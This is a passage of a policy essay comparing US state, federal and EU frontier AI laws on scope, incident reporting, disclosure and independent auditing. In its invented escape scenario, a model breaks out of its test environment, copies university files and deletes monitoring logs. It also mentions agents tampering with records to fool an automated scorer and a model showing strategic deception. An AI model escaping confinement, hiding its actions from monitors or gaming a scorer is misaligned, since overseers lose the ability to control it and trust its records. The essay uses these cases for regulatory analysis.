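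Many of the risks they describe do not come from any one model. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own models. An employee might sabotage the systems that a developer relies on for safety. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold, or combine a powerful agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge with a weaker model that has it. Rules about individual frontier models would miss many of these risks.

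A company-based law also makes it less important to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. Developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company could report at regular intervals on the capabilities it had discovered, and separately before any decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. This is fairly easy to answer, since courts can already treat connected companies as one, and both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count affiliates. A more serious objection is that a company might build something dangerous for much less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and doubt that strict limits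 on possessing such models would work for long without international coordination.

Spending is also hard to define. Their sample clause covers research meant to produce a model that can handle a wide range of tasks and reason about as well as a typical person, or better. A company that uses the same engineers and data centres for advertising, search and chatbots would have to decide how much of their cost counts as spending on that research. An outsider can probably estimate a data centre's computing power more easily than check that calculation.

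Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a compromise in which a law uses a compute threshold to identify developers but regulates the company's conduct as a whole. SB 53, signed less than three months after their paper appeared, does roughly this, since the framework it requires covers internal governance and security as well as testing. The FRONTIER Act goes further by using spending to set its tiers, but Cedar's $3 billion in spending still has no effect unless the company has a model above 10^26 operations.

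Congress could fix this by covering any company that passes either the compute test or the spending test. This would include some companies that spent a lot but built mediocre models. That seems acceptable for a duty to publish and report, because a company spending $1 billion on AI can afford the paperwork. It would be harder to justify for a rule that could halt the company's work.

### Models that stay inside the company

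A law that applied to models only after their public release would not have covered the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI never intended to release.

SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer that keeps a model to itself never has to publish a transparency report on it. But large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a confidential summary of any internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act have similar rules, but developers need an official's agreement to use a different schedule. The FRONTIER Act would also extend the top tier's outside assessments to internal use, and the Office of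 Rep. Lori Trahan says that federal emergency orders could restrict internal use.

Revenue thresholds in state laws work badly for models used internally. If Birch uses its model only to speed up its own research, the model may earn nothing, and Birch never reaches the $500 million in revenue that would trigger the internal-use duties. The FRONTIER Act does better, but Birch would still drop out of the large tier if its 36-month revenue fell from $60 million to $50 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover Birch even if it had no revenue.

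The argument for regulating internal use is strongest when a model helps to build or supervise other models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a model with aims different from its developer's could spread this failure to other systems by helping to create new models or monitor the company's security. Customers and outside researchers would have no chance to notice. A developer could also use a powerful model to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the company's other systems and strategies.

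The main difficulty is enforcement. Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that governments can feasibly regulate applications of AI, but that a verification problem makes frontier development fundamentally different from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. A regulator can buy access to a public product and test it, but for an internal model it has to rely on quarterly summaries from the developer. Requiring companies to prepare every experiment for inspection would also burden research. Periodic summaries keep that burden small, and asking for less is hard to defend after July. But a regulator can learn little from them if the developer has failed to notice what its own agents are doing, as happened at OpenAI.

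### Open weights and the companies that modify them

The American laws contain no general exemption for open-weight developers. SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing weights. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment. Neither law bans publishing weights, and their security requirements protect only weights that the developer has not released.

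The dispute is mostly about which risks an open-weight developer is responsible for. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include foreseeable harm that deploying a model would materially contribute to. Anyone who publishes weights can foresee that somebody will try to remove the safeguards. The law excludes dangerous information only if it is already publicly available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. The developer therefore cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's open model gives the same information.

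Supporters of open models can fairly object that a second model adds little danger if the first is freely available. But if the law accepted that excuse, each release would make the next one easier to justify. The exclusion matters more as open models approach the frontier, and it could discourage publication even without a ban.

The EU exempts some open-weight models from some duties. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and a developer loses it by charging for the model. If Cedar published its weights for free, it would still have to assess and reduce systemic risk.

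Someone who modifies a model can also become legally responsible as its provider, the AI Act's term for a developer that puts a model on the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the change is significant, and its guide for that is whether the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. This test applies only to outsiders. When the original developer trains its model further, the result remains the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

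Dogwood's 2 × 10^25 operations are less than a third of the original 9 × 10^25, so it would normally not become a provider. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a fixed threshold applies if the original developer keeps its compute secret and Dogwood cannot estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is one-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Dogwood has used six times that, so it would become a provider only because the other company kept its compute secret.

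Anyone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only their own changes, including the data they added. Someone who modifies a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

American law has no one-third rule. The original training and Dogwood's additions total 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold, but California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much compute. Dogwood itself used less than a fifth of it. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and the FRONTIER Act word this differently, which gives a regulator a slightly better argument that the combined total counts. On the most natural reading, Dogwood is still not covered.

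Both approaches measure how much a modifier trained the model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Removing a model's refusals takes far less training than teaching it new skills. Dogwood could use a tiny fraction of the compute in this example to make and publish a version with no safeguards, and it would probably have no duties as a developer under any of the five laws.

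## Is it enough to make developers publish and report?

The American laws in force mostly require the developers they cover to publish safety documents and report serious accidents. California's legislature first passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have held developers to a legal standard of care and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

### The bill California rejected

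SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required developers, before they began training a model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether they were following it. Before release, a developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it internally for much beyond training and testing.

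The bill also required yearly outside audits, a yearly compliance statement from a senior executive, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Data centres would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The main difference from later laws was the duty to take reasonable care, a standard courts already use in negligence cases. A court could have considered how good the developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with rivals' protocols. A developer that followed a bad protocol perfectly could still have broken the law. For violations that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for later violations. For a model whose training compute cost $500 million, those maximums would have been $50 million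 and $150 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to even basic functions. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, replied that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions" from US policymakers, Legal Dive reported.

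Newsom's point about smaller models is fair, but exactly a year after his veto he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold as the vetoed bill and also applies regardless of where people use the model. The biggest change was to the list of duties. That suggests the burden on developers mattered more to the outcome than the law's scope, although Newsom wrote more about scope in his veto message.

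Between the two bills, in June 2025, a group of experts commissioned by Newsom published a report that emphasised transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. The group was led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes. Wiener based SB 53 on the report, then narrowed the bill further to meet opponents' concerns. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the changes removed a requirement for outside audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it.

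### What developers have to publish and report

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its models against them, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report, so a developer that already publishes one may have little to add.

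New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law, but Cooley notes that it adds ownership disclosures and more regulatory oversight. Pozza, Scott and White write in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act. Illinois's SB 315 also relies on published frameworks.

The EU requires more than disclosure. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it write a framework and send a detailed report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The public may see only a summary. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but developers that don't sign must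 still comply with the Act.

Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act would create a similar set of federal duties. The table compares the incident deadlines, whistleblower protection and penalties.

| Law or bill | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Whistleblower protection | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 72 hours | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, where a violation causes harm or an imminent threat |
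| SB 53 | 15 days | Employees who handle the risk of safety incidents | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | None in the act | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 | 72 hours | None | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU AI Act and Code | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | Workers who report breaches of the Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

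Alder, the invented company that earned $9 billion last year, takes in about $1 million an hour, so one violation of SB 53 could cost it an hour's revenue. A violation of the FRONTIER Act that lasted 30 days could cost it $30 million, and the EU maximum would be $270 million. New York originally planned penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but an amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

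SB 53 also leaves a gap in its penalties. It requires every frontier developer to report serious incidents, but its penalty clause mentions only large developers. Birch, which has spent billions but earns little, would break the law by hiding an incident yet face no fine under that clause. Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act would apply its fines to every frontier developer.

Whistleblower protection matters because outsiders can rarely tell when a developer has failed to report something. SB 53 protects an employee who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people in the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also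 provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it.

But SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only people whose job includes dealing with the risk of safety incidents. A data-centre technician who notices strange traffic probably has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of illegal conduct, but a model can do something alarming without anyone breaking the law. MultiState reports that New York's final act omits whistleblower protection. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident to the government, but it has no rule against employers punishing employees who do so.

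### An invented escape

Suppose Alder is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. Over the weekend, the model finds a flaw in its test environment, reaches the internet and copies files from a university's server. It also deletes entries from the log that Alder's staff use to monitor it. At 9 a.m. on Monday, an engineer discovers all this and stops the model. Nobody has been harmed, and the model's weights never left the company.

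The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident, any one of which requires a report.

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them. This did not happen, though it would have if the model had copied its own weights to the university's server without permission.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Stolen university files are nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
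- The developer loses control of the model. This probably applies, because the model spent a weekend outside the environment that Alder had confined it to.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deleting log entries looks like deception, and Alder was testing hacking, not honesty. Alder could still dispute whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

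Alder would therefore have until 9 a.m. on Thursday to report, mainly because of the third trigger. The bill does not define loss of control, so Alder might argue that it could have stopped the model at any time. That would be hard to argue when Alder did not know where the model was for two days, but Congress could remove the doubt by defining the term. If the model had instead broken into a hospital's computers and put patients in imminent danger, Alder would have had to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

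The answer is different in California, where SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control or unauthorised access to weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. The remaining trigger is deception, which has the same debatable condition about higher catastrophic risk. Alder therefore might or might not have to report to California within 15 days.

The Hugging Face break-in raises the same problem. It injured nobody, and the only known motive for tampering with records was to fool an automated scorer, so a company in OpenAI's position could argue that SB 53 didn't require a report. A state seems to have little reason to want an incident reporting system that might miss the best-documented loss of control so far.

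The two laws' reporting deadlines also start at different points. California's runs from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, while the FRONTIER Act's runs from when the developer learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred, which is almost the wording of SB 1047. One of OpenAI's teams saw warning signs in late May, well before the company understood what its agents were doing. Under the federal wording, the government could argue that the 72 hours began in May, although the company could dispute whether one team's observations counted as the company's knowledge. That risk would give the company a reason to make sure such warnings reached someone who could interpret them.

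The EU's Code might give Alder five days, because it treats serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category. It is less clear how far this covers a model that a company never puts on the market.

### Who writes the standard?

Critics mainly complain that SB 53 holds developers to a standard they largely write themselves. The California Assembly committee's analysis confirms that the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover certain subjects, but it does not set a limit on acceptable risk, specify which tests the developer must run or define what result should stop a release.

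Suppose Alder could commit not to release any model that lets biology students complete more than half the steps of a dangerous laboratory task. Or it could say that it will review biological risks carefully and apply safeguards it considers appropriate. Both describe Alder's approach, but the first protects the public better. It also gives the attorney general something definite to enforce, so the second is safer for Alder. A law that punishes companies for breaking their frameworks can therefore discourage them from writing good ones.

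SB 1047 had two safeguards against this that SB 53 lacks. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail to check, and the duty of reasonable care applied even if the protocol was weak.

A developer can also change its framework. If the change is material, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. As the law is written, Alder could raise its biological threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that would have failed the old threshold, and explain the change on 31 March. It would still have to publish a summary of the model's risk assessment by the release date, and it could not make materially misleading statements about following its framework. But the law doesn't require a regulator to approve the new threshold.

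The FRONTIER Act would solve part of this problem. The new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. But the bill requires only that they cover the listed subjects, so the Under Secretary could write demanding standards or little more than a list of headings. The bill also keeps the 30-day period for explaining changes. Its rule against false statements is narrower than California's because it covers only knowingly false statements in the report on a new model.

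The EU's approach is stronger as written. Developers still choose many of their own thresholds under the Code, but the AI Act separately requires them to reduce systemic risk, so the Commission can object that a developer's framework is itself inadequate. Officials then have to judge what is adequate, and critics of regulation doubt that they know enough to do so.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It called the regime "foundational but limited". That seems about right, but the law is still useful because it turns a company's promises into legal duties. Before 2026, a developer in California could ignore its own framework with no specific penalty.

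### Learning before setting standards

Supporters of disclosure argue that governments do not yet know enough to write good technical standards. Developers know the most about their own models, and testing methods change quickly. A legislature that had fixed a list of required tests in 2025 would probably not have included one for a thousand agents sharing a secret message board. Developers might then have spent their time on old tests and missed a new danger.

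Disclosure is supposed to close this gap. Newsom's expert group compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. A government that can see a company's internal risk assessments can act on them, and outside researchers can check whether the tests make sense. Published frameworks also let one developer copy another's better methods. Once developers have reported enough incidents, lawmakers can write standards for problems they know exist.

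The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence for this. Anthropic and Meta found their own hacking incidents only after news of OpenAI's, which is the sort of learning a good reporting system should produce. A confidential report sent only to a government agency would not have had the same effect unless the agency passed on the warning.

SB 53 lets the state share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not require it to warn other developers. The public gets an annual summary without company names. An engineer trying to prevent the next escape would learn far more from the long technical account OpenAI eventually published than from that summary.

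The state also needs staff who can understand the reports and ask follow-up questions. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review them. But a report under SB 53 only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the incident involved internal use. The law does not give the office its own power to demand documents or interview engineers. Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary require more information by regulation, but it would not grant a general power to investigate either. Without that power, officials could receive more and more reports and still not know why the incidents keep happening.

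The tobacco comparison also depends on how quickly harm develops. Smoking kills over decades, so earlier disclosure would have given governments time to act. If AI failures grow worse gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, disclosure can lead to better rules before the worst happens. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the first serious failure could be irreversible, in which case waiting for evidence could be fatal. This disagreement about how AI will fail is probably the main one behind the dispute over disclosure.

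Even so, officials' ignorance excuses some omissions better than others. Officials may not know which biological test is best, but they don't need to know more about biology than Alder does to require a developer to state in advance what result would stop a release, and to give notice before changing that rule.

### Secrets, cost and compelled speech

Developers object that publishing their methods helps competitors, and that describing safeguards in detail helps attackers get around them. SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks are exempt from California's public records law.

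These protections are generous, perhaps too generous. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted safety protocol on request. SB 53 has no similar rule, so officials may have to sue, or use powers from other laws, to find out whether a company had good reason to remove a passage. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the unredacted version to the Under Secretary, which is a better compromise. But it would also let them withhold their "risk-prevention mechanisms" from the public, and that phrase could cover much of what outside researchers most want to examine.

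The FRONTIER Act also lets a developer delay the public report on a model if, for security reasons, it gives the model only to a few partners under confidentiality obligations. The developer must still send the report to the Under Secretary. A programme like Project Glasswing might qualify. The delay keeps attackers from learning about a powerful hacking model too early, but it also means the public might not know that the model exists.

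Storing confidential reports together creates a security risk, because foreign spies would be very interested in a government file listing the weaknesses of every leading model. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both limit access to officials who need the information, but those limits won't protect the reports if the agency's own security is weak. Collecting less detail would reduce the risk but also make the reports less informative.

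The cost objection is weaker for the basic duties. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with modest revenue has to publish little more than its website, a contact method, the release date, supported languages and types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A developer that can pay for a training run above 10^26 operations can cover the cost of publishing this. Complying with several laws at once is a larger burden. A developer might have to assess the same event under different definitions and send reports to California, New York and the EU on different deadlines. California can accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own, and Davis Polk notes that New York can too. If Congress passed such a rule, that would remove some of the duplication.

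The compelled-speech objection is more serious. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, although courts usually let it require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their products. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California sided with companies in two disclosure disputes. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and police categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to a rule requiring online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content.

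A developer could argue that a catastrophic risk assessment is also an opinion on a controversial question, and that the state cannot make it publish one. California could reply that the earlier cases were about lawful speech between people, whereas SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The state also doesn't tell developers what to conclude. Incident reports look easiest to defend because they mostly contain facts about an event, while a forecast of what a model might do is easier to challenge. A direct safety duty like the one in SB 1047 might be less open to this objection, because it regulates what a company does more than what it says.

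### Compliance so far

SB 53 is less than a year old, and California's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. The individual reports are confidential, so the public cannot count them or check whether companies are filing them on time.

The published documents are easier to judge. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 contains unflattering details that outsiders can use to challenge the decision to release the models. But Anthropic published long system cards before SB 53 required anything, so this card is weak evidence that the law changed its behaviour. The legislature's case for SB 53 was that some developers' voluntary reports were inconsistent or inadequate. The law would do the most good if it brought those developers up to the standard of the best, or stopped the best from publishing less.

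An early dispute showed how hard it can be to enforce a company's framework. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having High cyber capability, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting against the company's intentions. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but read it as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods.

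Whichever reading is right, OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence. Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so The Midas Project could not take the question to court under that law. A requirement for clear, testable commitments would have made the dispute easier to settle, and perhaps prevented it.

The EU is further along in one respect, because the Commission can require developers to answer its questions. It gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent requests for information that month. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a violation, and it is much too early to treat the requests as proof that the system works. But the Commission can fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers, and it can go on to demand changes or even restrict a model. California's Office of Emergency Services has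 no comparable power under SB 53 to make a developer explain a thin report.

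## Who should check what developers say?

Officials may not be able to tell when a developer's report is incomplete or mistaken, so someone with access to the company has to check it. The developer's own staff know the most and find out first, but they work for the company. Government institutes can test models without depending on the developer for fees. Private auditors can examine a company's records and controls, as accountants do. The newest option is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI risk.

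Lawmakers might want a checker to verify that a company followed its own framework, or to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. People tend to call both tasks an audit.

Suppose Alder, the largest of the invented developers, promises in its framework only to review biological risks carefully and apply the safeguards it considers appropriate. An auditor checking compliance would look for evidence of the review, and would have to pass Alder even if its safeguards were useless. Someone judging the risk could fail Alder, but would need to know a lot about biology and have a view on how much danger the public should bear.

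Compliance checks are still worth having. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a check would at least have meant that someone other than OpenAI interpreted the company's ambiguous sentence.

### What outside evaluators have found

The US government's CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute test models before and after release, but neither can force a developer to hand one over. Both have found serious flaws when developers cooperated. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two new vulnerabilities that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have taken control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

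The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had given the institute access that an ordinary customer would not have had. The institute could use versions of the models that did not refuse harmful requests, and could read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations.

In those cases the developer and the tester both wanted the flaw fixed. Their interests may differ when a finding could delay a launch. In 2025 Apollo Research, a British group that studies deception by AI models, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4. It found so much strategic deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version even inside the company, according to Anthropic's system card. Anthropic trained the model further, concluded that it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. Anthropic deserves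 credit for publishing Apollo's advice, but the company was free to ignore it.

Developers can also attach conditions to access. For METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, OpenAI shared some of the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this requirement, but readers can't know whether it affected the report.

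The Hugging Face investigation involved another kind of dependence. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the attackers. METR would have struggled to read so many messages without this help. But even an honest investigator is not fully independent if it needs the subject's money and software.

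### Regulatory markets

The IVO idea comes largely from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019 and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and are too slow to change them, and that self-regulating companies answer to nobody.

In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show how they would achieve it. Each AI company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government takes away the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target.

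Competing private regulators could work well for self-driving cars, because the government can count crashes and compare one regulator's clients with another's. Comparing regulators on how well they prevent catastrophes is much harder. A lax regulator and a strict one might both go ten years without a disaster, and the lax one would probably be cheaper, so competition would favor it. The government can only prevent this by examining the regulators' methods, which requires some of the expertise it was assumed to lack.

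### California and Illinois

An early version of California's SB 813 would have created something close to a regulatory market. The attorney general would have approved private bodies for three years at a time, and these bodies could have certified models and later withdrawn the certificates. Certification would also have given developers some protection from lawsuits, but legislators removed that protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how much the bill changed. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) names Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, as the bill's source.

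The final law, signed on 9 September 2026 and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly states that no developer has to hire an IVO. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how an auditor can gain or lose IVO status. An IVO must have suitable experts and stay free of control by the company it assesses. It may accept payment from that company at market rates, provided the amount doesn't depend on the result. Each year, it must report to the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but not on what it found at any company.

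A companion law, AB 1405, regulates people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law. From 2029 they must register with the state, and the public will be able to report their misconduct. An audit report must explain any deficiencies and list anything relevant that the auditor could not examine. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, and anyone who worked on something at a company must wait 12 months before auditing it.

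The rule is weaker for auditors who move to a company they have audited. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply to Alder as soon as the work is finished.

California has written rules for auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire any, because the legislature removed the audit requirement from SB 53. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to do so. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with its framework, where it departed from that framework, and how good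 its internal controls are, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315*.

Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act would require a yearly compliance audit much like Illinois's, and section 5 would add a licensed IVO to judge the risk itself.

| Law or bill | Who must hire a checker | What the checker examines | Start |
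|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Nobody | Risks of an AI system, if a company asks | State criteria due by January 2028 |
| AB 1405 | Nobody | Controls needed to comply with state law | Auditors must register from January 2029 |
| SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's framework | January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's framework | One year after enactment |
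| FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Very large frontier developers | Whether catastrophic risk is acceptable | One year after the government licenses an IVO with room for a client |

### How a federal IVO would work

To get a licence under section 5, an organisation would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the organisation's tests and its staff's qualifications, and how it would correct problems and keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that every part of the plan was adequate and that the organisation was independent of the AI industry. An IVO could hire specialists for part of the work, but would remain responsible for all of it.

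The developer would have to give its IVO unredacted documents and access to staff and systems. It could impose only narrow security rules, and the IVO would have to report any serious limit on what it saw. Section 4 would let a developer restrict compliance auditors more, by making them read documents on its premises and limiting their note-taking.

Suppose Alder's IVO finishes a report on 1 June. It must send the report to Alder and the Under Secretary at the same time, which gives Alder less chance to soften it. By 15 June, Alder must tell the IVO what it will do about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 1 July, Alder must send this opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the original report.

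The IVO would repeat this at least every six months. If it learned something that overturned an earlier finding, it would have to report that within seven days. If it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order.

Alder could face a fine of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report. But the U.S. House text does not itself require Alder to carry out the IVO's recommendations. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so section 5's force would depend largely on an official who has not yet been appointed.

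### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The IVO would have to judge whether Alder had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

An IVO could try to estimate the risk in steps. For a biological attack, it would estimate how many people might attempt one with the model's help, how often they would get past the safeguards, how much the model would improve their chances, and how many people a successful attack would kill. Tests provide some evidence on the safeguards and on how much the model helps. There is little evidence on how many people would try, and the number of deaths could range from a few dozen to many millions.

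These uncertainties can easily decide the result. Suppose Alder's model would bring benefits worth $9 billion a year, and the worst plausible misuse would kill 10 million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure US agencies use, the loss would be $100 trillion.

| Chance of the disaster in a year | Expected loss | Does the model pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | No, narrowly |
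| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | Yes |

Nobody can reliably tell these three probabilities apart. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on such estimates applies fully here. If an IVO gives any real weight to the possibility of human extinction, the expected loss could exceed the benefits of almost any model.

The benefits are also hard to measure. Alder would supply most of the figures and would want them to be high. The bill doesn't specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only its improvement over models already on sale, which might be small. For a research prototype that a company never plans to release, any estimate of the benefits might be little more than a guess about later products. An IVO made up of security engineers and biologists would have no special skill at making these estimates.

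The test also allows some bad decisions even when the numbers are right. A model with benefits worth $9 billion and expected harm of $5 billion would pass even if Alder had refused to spend $10 million on a safeguard that would halve the harm. The duty of reasonable care in SB 1047 would probably have prohibited that refusal, because courts compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Congress could add a similar requirement. IVOs would find it easier to apply than the current test, because they could check whether Alder had omitted a cheap safeguard without having to determine the model's total risk.

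### Auditors who depend on their clients

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who wants an AI safety law in Utah, said in December 2026 that lawmakers there were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia thought the public strongly supported mandatory audits.

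Financial auditing shows why this is a problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work there. It approved accounts that hid huge debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that in 46% of the audits it reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. (The board deliberately looks at many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.)

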